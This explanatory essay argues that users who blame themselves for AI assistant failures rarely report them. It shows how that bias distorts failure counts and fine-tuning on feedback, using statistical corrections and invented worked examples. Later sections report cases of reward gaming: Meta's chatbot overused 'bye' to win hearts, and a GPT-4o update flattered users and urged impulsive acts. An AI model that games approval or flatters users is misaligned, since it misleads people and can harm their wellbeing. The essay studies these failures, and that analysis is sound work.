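It is hard to tell from a chat log whom a user blames for a failure. One participant got an incomplete answer that ignored details of the request, said "This is not a good fix", and soon switched to editing by hand. Another said "I can't really describe it to ChatGPT" and worked alone for about 19 minutes. The first faulted the assistant and the second doubted their own ability to explain, but in both logs the messages stop. A third, who kept changing prompts without effect, said, "I don't know if it's a problem with my prompts or with ChatGPT."

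People also give up on companies' customer service chatbots. Zhang, Liang and Wu (2024), in *When chatbots fail*, interviewed 23 people and found four kinds of response: seeking support from others, trying to solve the problem, accepting it and withdrawing. Some interviewees felt angry or betrayed, while others felt a "passive defeat".

Users who tell other people about a failure may do so where the developer can read it. unitQ's *Chat GPT* (2026), a page from a company that analyses customer feedback, counted 171,305 pieces of feedback about ChatGPT in Apple's and Google's app stores in the 30 days to 9 November 2026. The main themes were an interface that was hard to navigate, unsatisfactory behaviour and slow performance. Developers can learn from such reviews that people are unhappy, but the reviews don't include the conversations that prompted them. The tenant would probably not write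 a review about a missing clause if she thought she should have asked for it.

### Whether self-blame stops people complaining

Consumer researchers have long studied how people's explanations of a failure affect what they do about it. *Consumer Reactions to Product Failure* (Folkes, 1984) is an early example that applied attribution theory to faulty products. Dissatisfaction alone is a poor guide to who will complain. It explains only about 15% of the variation in complaining, according to *Variations in Consumer Postpurchase Responses* (Halstead, 1990).

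The most useful figures on self-blame come from a survey published in 2000 on self-service technology, such as cash machines, petrol pumps that take cards, and online shops. Respondents described an experience that stood out as especially good or bad, and 364 described a bad one. The researchers sorted the bad experiences by cause and asked each person whether they had complained to the company.

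| What went wrong | Share of bad experiences | Share who complained |
|---|---|---|
| The technology failed | 43% | 55% |
| The service had unwelcome rules, fees or delays | 19% | 51% |
| Something went wrong afterwards, such as a lost order | 17% | 68% |
| The technology was slow or confusing | 17% | 30% |
| The customer made a mistake | 4% | 25% |

Overall, 51% of dissatisfied customers complained. Of the roughly 15 who acknowledged a mistake of their own, about four complained, which is about half the overall rate. With so few people, the true rate for this group could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 50%.

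Customers who found the technology slow or confusing were also unlikely to complain. They could usually finish what they were doing, and the researchers suspected that these customers didn't expect a complaint to change the design. Many failures of chat assistants are similar, because the user can get the answer some other way. Many users who blame themselves might therefore have kept quiet anyway, and self-blame may reduce complaints by much less than half.

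*The effects of customer service on consumer complaining behavior* found that what dissatisfied customers expected a complaint to achieve was the main factor in whether they asked the seller to fix the problem or left and criticised the seller to others. Self-blame may discourage complaints partly by lowering this expectation, since a customer who thinks she broke the product has little hope of a refund. *A meta-analysis of relationships linking service failure attributions to customer outcomes* found that people's emotions depended more on whether they thought the company could have prevented the failure than on whether they thought its cause would last. The tenant is unlikely to be angry with the developer if she thinks an assistant can only answer what people type.

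There is some evidence that self-blame can have the opposite effect. RetailWire's *Study: Consumers Complain More When It’s Their Fault* describes an experiment at the University of British Columbia in which people tried to assemble a food processor and make a smoothie. The researchers made sure everyone failed. They led one group to think the failure was their own fault and told the other that everybody was having problems with the machine. In the first group, 79% shifted blame to something else, compared with 28.5% in the second.

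These figures show whom people blamed, not how many complained, so they don't support the article's headline. They do suggest that people who feel incompetent may turn against the company to protect their self-esteem. But failing to make a smoothie in an experiment is probably more embarrassing than getting a poor summary at home. In the second group, 43% still blamed themselves, which fits what Norman saw.

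Customers who blame themselves also seem more likely to stay. In the survey from 2000, customers who had made a mistake were more willing to use the service again and recommend it than customers whose order was lost or who found the technology confusing. In *Effects of product failure severity and locus of causality*, an experiment with 366 people, consumers thought best of a brand when they had caused the failure, though less so when the consequences were severe. *My bad* found that a failure left people about equally dissatisfied with self-service and full service, but discouraged them less from using self-service again. A developer who watches for users leaving may therefore miss failures that users blame on themselves.

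These results apply only partly to free or cheap software. In the survey from 2000, most of the people who complained phoned the company or went there in person, often because they had money or goods to recover. Giving an AI assistant's answer a thumbs-down brings no refund and usually no better answer, while trying again takes seconds. So whoever they blame, users of an assistant have less reason to complain than a bank customer whose card is stuck in a machine.

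Self-blame can remove only a few reports if users rarely report failures anyway. Suppose users give explicit feedback on 1% of the failures they blame on the assistant. If self-blame halves that rate, the developer loses one report for every 200 failures that users blame on themselves. In the self-service survey, about half of dissatisfied customers complained, so the same halving would remove about 50 reports per 200 failures. Self-blame might also reduce reporting by a smaller proportion for assistants, because pressing a button is less awkward than admitting a mistake to a bank clerk. We can't tell from the consumer figures whether it does.

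### How often people use the buttons

Published feedback rates depend heavily on what the researchers counted. In *Reading Between the Lines*, users of Google's Cider Chat rated about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Those ratings were spread over about 120 of 6,300 conversations, or 2%. Even if each of those conversations had a different user, at least about two-thirds of the 372 users never rated a turn in nine weeks. In *UXBench*, dislikes came to 0.16% of sessions.

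People more often express dissatisfaction in the chat itself. *Feedback by Design* cites a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations, just under 4% of which contained feedback in the user's own messages. Much of this feedback was as brief as "wrong" or "The flow is not natural", so the developer had to work out what the problem was.

When people do use the buttons, their ratings can be mostly positive. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that 75.7% of the ratings it analysed for Anthropic's Claude were thumbs-up in October 2024, and 73.4% in November. It analysed exactly 42,857 ratings from each month, which suggests a fixed sample size, so the figures don't show how often people used the buttons. If Cider Chat's ratings were also about three-quarters positive, its developers would have received roughly 50 thumbs-downs, or one for every 720 turns.

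*Who's in Charge?* warns that people who rate answers are a self-selected group whose conversations may differ from typical ones. Inexperienced users may be especially unlikely to rate answers. All five inexperienced users interviewed for *Feedback by Design* said either that they hadn't known they could give feedback or that ChatGPT had never asked for it. Five people are too few to show how common this is, but a developer could fix this more easily than it could change whom users blame.

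Each click can still be valuable. When a user rates one of Claude's answers, Anthropic receives the conversation up to that point and keeps it longer than ordinary chats. The developer can then see which answer the user disliked and what she had asked, but not why she disliked it. A written report can supply the reason. The developer would learn far more about the tenant's summary from "It left out the renewal clause" than from a thumbs-down.

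### Designing the reporting channel

Developers have good reason to keep feedback quick. GitLab's *Phase 1 DAP User Feedback*, a design for the software company's own assistant, aims partly to avoid disrupting people's work. It puts thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on every answer, and a click adds only the rating and the time to the data that GitLab already collects. But buttons like these, and general "report a problem" links, collect feedback only from users who choose to give it.

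To report a failure through a link, the user must also decide that there is a problem and that the developer is responsible for fixing it. The secretaries in Norman's example had a way to report problems and never used it for the keyboard. But they described the trouble when someone asked.

That suggests asking people what happened without asking whose fault it was. An assistant could ask users "Did you get what you needed?" after a random sample of conversations. The tenant could answer "no" and still believe she should have asked about renewal. If the assistant then asked what was missing, she could mention the clause without blaming anyone.

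The support for this proposal is indirect. In Wenzel et al.'s experiment, the Black participants who felt more self-conscious after more errors still rated the voice assistant lower when asked. But the experiment did not compare a neutral question with a "report a problem" link, and people may answer a researcher more readily than they fill in a box on a screen.

*Feedback by Design* tested FeedbackGPT, a chat assistant with six interface features meant to make feedback easier. Twenty people did one task with it and another with ordinary ChatGPT, and they gave more and better feedback with FeedbackGPT. The study tested the features together, so it can't show how much each one helped. It was also about feedback that helps the assistant finish the current task, and people may be less willing to write a report that only helps the developer.

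The neutral question should be about the conversation the user has just had. Most of Tie and colleagues' 26 participants rated ChatGPT 4 out of 5 for helpfulness overall, although 17 had wanted to stop using it at some point. A question about the assistant in general would not have revealed much of their trouble.

Timing is harder to get right. If the assistant had asked the tenant right after she read the summary, she would have said that she had what she needed, because she had not yet found the clause it omitted. By the next day she would have known about it, but other users would have forgotten their conversations or solved the problem and lost interest. A developer could ask some users immediately and others later, and compare the answers.

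Random sampling also limits how often the question interrupts people. Cider Chat's users averaged 17 conversations in nine weeks, or about 100 a year. If the assistant asked after one conversation in a hundred, the average user would see the question about once a year. An assistant with a million conversations a day would still ask it 10,000 times daily. People who ignore the question may differ from those who answer it, and random sampling does not correct for that.

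A random sample is poor at finding rare failures. Suppose a fault affects ten out of a million conversations each day. If 1% of the affected users report it through a link, the developer will hear about it roughly every ten days. If the assistant instead asks for feedback after 1% of conversations and 5% of people answer, the sample will catch the fault about once every 200 days. These rates are invented, but the gap would remain under most realistic assumptions, so a developer who adds the feedback question should also keep the reporting link.

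Making it easier to report failures will also bring in more mistaken reports. Tie and colleagues listed what had contributed to the failures they saw, and about a third of the entries were things the user had done, such as writing a vague prompt or skimming the answer. One participant broke a web page by renaming a file that ChatGPT's code depended on, then blamed ChatGPT. People whose requests no assistant could have met will also answer "no" to the neutral question.

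How much these mistakes matter depends on how the developer uses the answers. A mistaken "no" in a large sample makes the estimate of dissatisfaction slightly less accurate, while a mistaken written report takes up the time of whoever investigates it. Investigating it may still be useful, because several people making the same mistake can point to a fault in the design. If many users break their web pages by renaming the same file, for example, the assistant could warn them not to rename it.

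## How missing reports distort failure counts

A common failure can produce fewer reports than a rare one, because some failures are harder to notice than others and some are more likely to make users blame themselves. This is selective reporting, in which the chance of a report depends on the kind of failure or the kind of user, so the reports are not a fair sample of the failures. A developer who counts reports to decide which failures to fix first might therefore put a rare failure ahead of a common one.

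### A formula for expected reports

For one kind of failure, the number of reports a developer can expect is:

expected reports = F × n × [s × r_self + (1 − s) × r_tool]

F is the number of failures, and n is the share of them that users notice. Of the users who notice, a share s blame themselves. Those who blame themselves report the failure with probability r_self, and those who blame the assistant report it with probability r_tool. The part in square brackets is the average reporting probability among users who notice.

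The formula assumes that everyone who notices a failure blames either themselves or the assistant, but some users blame both and others blame nobody. It also leaves out mistaken reports.

The numbers in this example are invented. An assistant produces garbled output 10,000 times and misreads a request 10,000 times. Users notice 90% of the garbled outputs and 60% of the misread requests. Of those who notice, 10% blame themselves for garbled output and 70% for a misread request. Users who blame the assistant report the failure 5% of the time, and users who blame themselves report it 0.5% of the time.

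| | Garbled output | Misread request |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Failures that users notice | 9,000 | 6,000 |
| Users who blame the assistant | 8,100 | 1,800 |
| Their reports | 405 | 90 |
| Users who blame themselves | 900 | 4,200 |
| Their reports | 4.5 | 21 |
| All reports | about 410 | 111 |

Going by the reports, garbled output looks 3.7 times as common as misread requests. Users notice garbled output 9,000 times and misread requests 6,000 times, which accounts for a factor of 1.5. Attribution accounts for the remaining factor of about 2.5, because users who notice a failure report garbled output 4.55% of the time on average and misread requests 1.85% of the time.

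The attribution factor depends on how much less likely self-blaming users are to report. In the example, they are a tenth as likely to report as other users, which may be far too low. In the survey of self-service customers from 2000, people who admitted a mistake complained about half as often as dissatisfied customers overall. If self-blame only halved the reporting probability in the example, the attribution factor would be about 1.5 and the whole gap 2.2. If self-blame had no effect on reporting, only the gap from noticing would remain.

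### An improvement that did not happen

Suppose the developer now publishes advice on writing better prompts. The advice prevents no failures, but it convinces more users that a misread request is their own fault, and s rises from 0.7 to 0.9. Reports of misread requests fall by almost half, from 111 to 57, and the developer may conclude that the advice worked.

If self-blame only halved the reporting probability, the same change would cut reports by 15%. Real advice would probably also prevent some failures, and it is impossible to tell from the count alone how much of a drop came from better requests and how much from users who had stopped complaining.

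A rise in reports can also be mistaken for a rise in failures. If a redesign made the assistant seem more independent and s fell from 0.7 to 0.3, reports would rise from 111 to 219 without any extra failures, which could set off an alarm based on report counts.

### When missing reports matter

Statisticians would treat the unreported failures as missing data. Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976) sets out when a researcher can ignore the process that made data go missing. The main condition is that the data are "missing at random", which usually means that once the researcher has accounted for everything on record, the chance that a value is missing does not depend on the value itself.

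Suppose phone users press feedback buttons half as often as laptop users, and nothing else affects who presses them. The developer knows which device each person used, so it can adjust for the difference. Reports lost to self-blame are harder to adjust for because they are not missing at random. Whether a user reports depends on what went wrong and whom she blamed, and without a report the developer usually knows neither.

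Researchers have used the term "missing at random" inconsistently, as Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) note in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, defines it more strictly, as missingness that has nothing to do with the outcome. The phone example would not meet this definition if phone users also had more failures. Manski considers the assumption rarely credible for data collected by passive observation. Ordinary user feedback is collected this way.

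*Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) shows how far voluntary ratings can differ from a random sample. The researchers asked 5,400 listeners of Yahoo's internet radio service to rate ten songs picked at random, and compared these ratings with ones the same people had chosen to give earlier. Ratings of four and five stars were many times rarer for the random songs. About 94% of listeners said they "very often" rated songs they loved, compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about.

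Some of this difference arose because listeners could steer the service towards music they liked, so they had heard more of it. But when a listener had rated the same song both ways, the two ratings mostly agreed, so being asked did not seem to change people's opinions much.

Feedback on assistants is also unrepresentative in some ways. Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to positive feedback were slightly lower in quality and more toxic than requests picked at random.

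### Dividing by the reporting probability

If the developer knows how likely each kind of failure is to produce a report, it can correct the counts by dividing the number of reports by that probability. In the invented example, a misread request has a 1.11% chance of leading to a report (0.6 × 1.85%), so each report represents about 90 failures, and the 111 reports correspond to 10,000 misread requests. Garbled output has a 4.095% chance, so each report represents about 24 failures, and the 409.5 reports correspond to 10,000 garbled outputs.

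Statisticians call this inverse propensity weighting, where the propensity is the probability of observing a case. In *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016), Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues applied it to recommender systems, which suggest films or products. They started with a complete set of film ratings, partly filled in by a model, and hid about 95% of them. Low ratings were the most likely to be hidden, since people rarely rate films they dislike.

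They then compared some invented recommenders. One wrongly predicted five stars for some films that users would have given one star, and another did so for films that users would have given four. The first was worse, with an average error of 0.102 stars against 0.026. On the visible ratings alone, however, the first seemed much better (0.011 against 0.173), because most of the ratings that would have exposed its errors were missing. Weighting the visible ratings corrected both estimates to the true values.

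The weights must differ between kinds of failure. If the developer in the example knew only that 2.6% of all failures led to a report and used that figure for both kinds, it would estimate about 15,700 garbled outputs and 4,300 misread requests. The total would be right, but misread requests would still look much rarer than garbled outputs.

Weighting also magnifies chance variation. With 111 reports expected, the actual number could easily fall between 90 and 132. The corrected estimate would then range from about 8,100 to 11,900 failures.

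### When the correction fails

Dividing by the reporting probability works only if that probability is above zero. If users who blame themselves never report, no weight can account for them, because there are no reports to multiply. The developer then receives 90 reports of misread requests, all from users who blame the assistant. Dividing by these users' 5% reporting probability gives 1,800 users, and allowing for unnoticed failures raises the estimate to 3,000 failures, when the true number is 10,000.

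The developer could still calculate the 10,000 figure if it knew from another source that 70% of the users who noticed a failure had blamed themselves. But it would not know what had gone wrong in those users' conversations, and those failures may differ from the reported ones.

Medical statisticians face the same problem when they reweight data from patients who stay in a trial to represent those who leave. *Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands* explains that if one kind of patient is certain to drop out, no similar patients are left to reweight, and a bigger trial will not help. In the extreme case of Norman's keyboard, the secretaries never reported pressing the wrong key. To estimate the number of failures, the designer would have had to divide zero reports by a reporting probability of zero, so his records were consistent with any number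 of failures.

The correction also fails if the developer uses the wrong probability. Suppose the developer calculated the 1.11% figure before publishing its prompting advice and kept using it afterwards. It would divide 57 reports by 0.0111 and estimate about 5,100 misread requests, when there were still 10,000. The corrected estimate would show the same false improvement as the uncorrected count, but more convincingly.

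*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) tested this sort of problem by hiding some answers in a consumer survey and using a statistical correction to estimate the full result. It calculated ranges that should contain the true purchase rate 95% of the time. The ranges contained the true rate in 96.7% of runs when the chance of a missing answer depended strongly on recorded information, but in only 4.2% when that chance depended on the answer itself.

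Rough estimates of the probabilities can still be better than none. In Schnabel and colleagues' film experiment, the weighted estimates were never worse than the unweighted ones, even when the researchers estimated the probabilities from very little data. But that data was a random sample of ratings, and a developer with only voluntary reports has no such sample.

### Which numbers exist for real assistants

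Researchers have estimated F, the number of failures, for some collections of conversations. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had an AI model review 100,000 WildChat conversations, and it classified 63% as containing a failure. Among those, the user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79%, the failure was visible in 12%, and 9% were mixed.

We cannot calculate n from the 79%, because that figure combines users who did not notice a failure with users who noticed and said nothing. Nearly two-thirds of the conversations ended after one user message, and the invisible share was only 50% among longer conversations. The researchers checked the labels largely by comparing two AI models with each other, so the failure rate also depends on what those models label as a failure.

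When Potts and Sudhof had newer models answer 2,000 of the single requests, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to below 10%. They report that most of the remaining failures were still invisible. But no user saw these answers, so the test can't show what users would have noticed.

The closest evidence on reporting probabilities comes from Google's Cider Chat. *Reading Between the Lines* used an AI model to detect satisfaction or dissatisfaction in what users typed, and found it in about 8% of turns, or roughly 2,900. Only 32 of those turns, about 1%, also had a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Typing a complaint may make a click seem unnecessary, and the AI model matched human readers in only 75% of the cases they checked. Still, the 5% reporting probability in the invented example may be too high. Lowering both reporting probabilities by the same proportion would leave the 3.7-fold gap unchanged.

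To work out how much feedback self-blame removes, a developer would still need s and the difference between r_self and r_tool. s is unknown for chatbot users, and nobody seems to have measured the difference for assistants.

### Estimating the missing numbers

Researchers can sometimes estimate the reporting probability from reports alone. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) examines residents' reports to city authorities about problems such as fallen trees. A neighbourhood with few reports might have few fallen trees or residents who seldom report them. The researchers distinguished between these explanations by using repeat reports of the same problem. The first report shows that a tree has fallen, and how quickly others follow shows how readily people report it. They found that people in some neighbourhoods reported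 problems three times as quickly as people in others.

Usually only one person sees a chat assistant's answer, so repeat reports of the same failure will be rare, unlike reports of a fallen tree that many people may walk past. For failures that its own software can detect, a developer can instead estimate the reporting probability from its logs. If it logged 10,000 garbled outputs and received 410 reports of them, the probability is 4.1%. This doesn't work for misread requests, because they look like ordinary conversations in the logs.

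For those, the developer can ask a random sample of users whether they got what they needed and, if not, what went wrong and why. Suppose the 10,000 misread requests in the example occurred among a million conversations, and users answer for 20,000 of those conversations. The developer should learn of about 120 misread requests that users noticed, with about 84 of those users blaming themselves. That gives an s of 0.7, with a margin of error of about 0.08. It also implies about 6,000 noticed failures in the full million, so 111 reports would mean that users reported 1.85% of the failures they noticed.

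To separate r_self from r_tool, the developer must also ask people who send reports what they think caused the failure. If 21 of the 111 blamed themselves, r_self is 21 divided by 4,200, or 0.5%. The developer should count reports only from people outside the survey, since someone who has just described a problem has less reason to report it again.

The sample can be small compared with ordinary feedback. For the Yahoo radio data, Schnabel and colleagues used about 2,700 of the randomly requested ratings to estimate the probabilities for more than 300,000 voluntary ones. Weighting then cut the squared error of their predictions from 1.89 to 0.99. But most people ignore surveys. If one user in twenty answered, a developer would have to ask 400,000 people to get 20,000 answers.

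A survey also misses failures that users have not noticed. To find those, independent reviewers can judge the same 20,000 conversations without seeing the users' survey answers. If the reviewers find 200 misread requests and users noticed 120 of them, n is 0.6. Someone has to recheck the cases where a user was unhappy with a response the reviewers accepted, because the user may have wanted something she never mentioned, or the reviewers may have missed an omission.

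Paying people to read 20,000 conversations is expensive, so a developer would probably use an AI reviewer for most of them. Its count needs correcting too. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a formula that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the reviewer flags, and specificity is the share of sound conversations that it passes. The developer estimates both from conversations that people have labelled. For example, if 1% of conversations contain a misread request and the reviewer has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, it will flag about 2.8% of conversations. The formula corrects the 2.8% to 1%.

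When failures are rare, a small error in the specificity estimate greatly changes the corrected rate. If the true specificity were 98.5% and the developer still used 98%, the corrected rate would be about 0.4% instead of 1%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of a related problem when developers compare two models. If the reviewer is better at judging one model's answers than the other's, using the same correction for both can create a difference that isn't real. A developer comparing its assistant before and after an update should therefore have people label conversations from both versions.

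AI reviewers may also miss the failures that only users can point out. Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied cases in which a model fixed an answer only when it saw the user's feedback. In real conversations, an AI judge preferred the fixed answer only 34% to 54% of the time, depending on which model had written it. These figures are uncertain because human readers often disagreed with the software used to determine whether an answer was fixed. The software was much more reliable on answers with deliberately planted errors, where the judge preferred the fixed answer 55% of the time for the larger model and 81% for the smaller one.

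### Giving a range instead

A developer that can't run a survey or a review, or that gets too few responses, can still give a range. The most cautious method, which Manski describes, makes no assumption about the people who did not answer. Suppose 5% of the users asked respond, and a tenth of them say they did not get what they needed. The true dissatisfaction rate is 0.5% if everyone else was satisfied and 95.5% if nobody else was. The width of the range equals the share of missing answers. If 80% responded and a tenth of them were dissatisfied, the range would narrow to between 8% and 28%.

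Some statisticians have dismissed such ranges as too wide to be worth reporting. Manski replies that a wide range shows how little researchers can conclude from the data, and that they should add assumptions only when they can defend them.

AI reviewers can help narrow the range. In *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026) had language models read 3,300 customer-service conversations from the Chinese retailer JD.com and judge how well each had gone. These judgments narrowed the range for average satisfaction by about 89%. The method allows for inaccurate judgments, but it assumes that among equally satisfied customers, the judgments are unrelated to who leaves a rating. The researchers used AI to simulate customers' decisions about whether to leave a rating, so the method still needs testing on real decisions.

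Self-blame could violate that condition, because a vague request may lead an AI reviewer to judge the conversation more harshly and also make the user less likely to complain. Chen and colleagues found that the safest questions to ask the AI were factual ones, such as whether the customer's problem was resolved. A developer worried about self-blame should probably ask the same kind of question and avoid asking how well the user explained herself.

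A developer can also work from a plausible range of reporting probabilities. Suppose it believes that users report between 2% and 6% of garbled outputs and between 0.5% and 2% of misread requests. Its 410 reports of garbled output would then correspond to between about 6,800 and 20,500 cases, and its 111 reports of misread requests to between about 5,600 and 22,200. Because these ranges overlap, the developer could not tell which problem was more common.

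## Fine-tuning on feedback from users

A developer who only counts reports can allow for missing ones by correcting the total or giving it as a range. Missing feedback is harder to allow for in fine-tuning, which turns each rated answer into an example for the next model to imitate or avoid. When users blame themselves for a failure and leave the answer unrated, the model learns nothing from it. If the developer treats their silence as approval, the model may learn to repeat the failure.

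### How a rating changes a model

To build an assistant, developers first train a model to predict text and then to imitate good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, receives a score for each one and becomes more likely to write the kind that scores well. For ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the score combines several signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

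Users' ratings can become one of these signals in three steps:

1. The developer saves each rated answer with the conversation before it, and labels it good or bad.
2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict that label.
3. The assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely.

The reward model makes up for scarce ratings because it can score any number of answers that no user has rated. It also carries any bias in the ratings over to those scores.

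*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta fine-tuned its chatbot on feedback from users. Users can press and hold an answer to give it a heart, and about one answer in 1,000 gets one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million answers, 100,000 of them with hearts, to predict which answers would get a heart. The chatbot then wrote four answers to each request and learned from the best-scoring one. Separate reward models scored helpfulness and safety.

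Developers can also skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the labels. A common way of doing so, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs two answers to the same request, one marked as better, and users seldom provide that. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced a method that needs only a good or bad label for a single answer, which is what a thumbs button supplies. They named it after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. KTO gives each labelled answer a value and trains the model to make the average value as high as possible:

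value of an answer labelled good = w_good × σ(β × (r − z))

value of an answer labelled bad = w_bad × σ(β × (z − r))

Here r measures how much more likely the model is to write this answer than it was before training (the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities). z is roughly the average of r over the model's answers. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how quickly the value levels off. Training therefore raises r for good answers and lowers it for bad ones. The developer chooses the weights w_good and w_bad, which matter when one label is much rarer than the other.

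KTO did at least as well as DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, and it kept up with DPO even when the researchers removed up to 90% of the good examples. Newer methods have appeared, but developers can still use KTO through a popular training library, as Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* documents.

### How to treat an answer nobody rated

Most answers have no rating, so the developer has to decide what to do with them. In the invented example from earlier, users reported only 111 of 10,000 misread requests, for which many blamed themselves, but about 410 of 10,000 garbled outputs. Three treatments of the unrated answers produce very different training data:

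| Treatment of unrated answers | Misread requests | Garbled output |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 111 bad | 410 bad |
| Count them as acceptable | 111 bad, 9,889 good | 410 bad, 9,590 good |
| Drop them, and weight each report by how rarely users report that failure | 111 bad, each counting about 90 times | 410 bad, each counting about 24 times |

If the developer drops the unrated answers, training pushes the model away from both garbled output and misread requests, but it includes nearly four times as many examples of garbled output as of misread requests. In that case, self-blame weakens the training against misread requests without reversing it.

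Counting silence as acceptable can make training push the model towards a failure instead of away from it. Suppose a share p of similar answers are labelled "good", and w_good and w_bad are the weights on good and bad labels. KTO's formula implies that training pushes the model towards such answers whenever w_good × p is greater than w_bad × (1 − p). Good labels outnumber bad ones by 23 to 1 for garbled output and by 89 to 1 for misread requests, so with equal weights, training would push the model towards both failures. If a bad label counted 50 times as much as a good one, training would push the model away from garbled output but still towards misreading requests.

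Giving bad labels 100 times the weight would fix both, but the developer can't raise the weight indefinitely. If one sound answer in 1,000 gets a mistaken thumbs-down, a weight above 999 would train the model away from sound answers too. The range of weights that works narrows as users blame themselves more often.

A reward model trained on the same labels would do a little better, because it learns how often each kind of answer goes without complaint: 99.9% of the time for sound answers, 98.9% for misread requests and 95.9% for garbled output. It would correctly score misread requests below sound answers, but only slightly below, and well above garbled output.

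Weighting by the reporting probability restores the balance between the two failures if the developer knows the probabilities. But although 70% of the users who noticed a misread request blamed themselves, only 21 of the 111 reports come from such users. The weighted examples would therefore mostly come from users confident enough to blame the assistant. If self-blaming users write shorter or vaguer requests, the model would be trained on few of them.

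The developer could correct this as well by asking everyone who reports a failure who they blame. Each report from a self-blaming user would then stand for 200 noticed failures, and every other report for 20. But then 21 conversations would make up 70% of the weighted data, and a single mistaken report among them could noticeably affect the model.

At Meta, Han and colleagues gave a label of 0 to every answer that didn't receive a heart, so a failure got the same label whether the user blamed herself or the chatbot. Self-blame does less damage to this kind of signal than to one that depends on complaints. But about 999 answers in 1,000 have no heart, and most of them are presumably fine. The tenant's summary would get the same label as a complete one that she read without reacting.

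Developers could also label answers by what happened next. Contextual AI, the company behind KTO, suggests that a business could mark an answer as desirable if it led to a sale. That label wouldn't depend on whom the customer blamed for a failure, though she might buy something despite a bad answer. For code, the developer could check whether the program ran. A lease summary has no such outcome for the developer to observe, since the tenant might not discover the consequences of an error for a year.

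### When approval misleads training

Users' approval can also teach a model the wrong thing. Han and colleagues tested three versions of Meta's chatbot on live users, with at least a million requests each. The version that gave the most weight to heart reactions received 28% more of them than the version that gave them none, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. People often give a heart as they end a conversation, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot learned to use the word more often. The share of answers containing it rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and in some conversations it appeared in every message.

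The chatbot also ended about half as many answers with a question such as "How can I help you further?" Such a question might have brought the tenant back to ask about renewal.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this raised safety concerns, including about users' mental health.

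The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the problem.

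OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop the update. The automated tests generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users also seemed to like the new model in an A/B test, which gives a new model to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over their impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

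The company watched the early reactions over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. That night, to limit the harm quickly, the company changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account a few days later, it said it would treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests looked good, add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some models early.

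In this case, users' approval misled training, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that self-blame played a part. The users in the A/B test liked an answer that was bad for them, whereas the tenant disliked her summary once she had found the clause but blamed herself. In both situations the ratings are higher than the answers deserve, but the remedies differ. A developer can guard against flattery by giving users' approval less weight, but that wouldn't recover complaints that users never made.

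Measuring long-term satisfaction may not recover the lost feedback either. It could detect whether a flattering assistant loses its appeal after a few weeks, but it could still miss failures that users blame on themselves, since those users seem more likely to keep using the assistant.

OpenAI changed several things at once and published no figures, so its account also can't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed. The company still considers a thumbs-down useful because it "usually means something went wrong".

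### Feedback in what users type next

Because ratings are so rare, researchers have tried to train models on implicit feedback. The usual categories of such feedback come from *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024), which adapted them from earlier work on chatbot errors. One of the three researchers read 300 conversations from the LMSYS collection, excluded those that were offensive or not in English, and found 101 pieces of feedback in the remaining 223.

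| What the user does | Example | Cases | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 | None |
| Asks for clarification or something missing | "Are you sure?" | 24 | None |
| Points out an error and how to fix it | "No, I wanted..." | 18 | Bad example |
| Points out an error only | "That's incorrect" | 13 | Bad example |
| Approves | "Thank you!" | 9 | Good example |

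A self-blaming user is most likely to appear in the first two rows, because she can rephrase a request or ask for a missing detail without accusing the assistant. These rows account for 61 of the 92 negative cases, and the researchers used none of them as bad examples. They had far more negative feedback than they needed, so they kept the kinds they expected to be clearest. That makes sense for showing that feedback is useful, but a developer who did the same would train mostly on failures that users blamed on the assistant.

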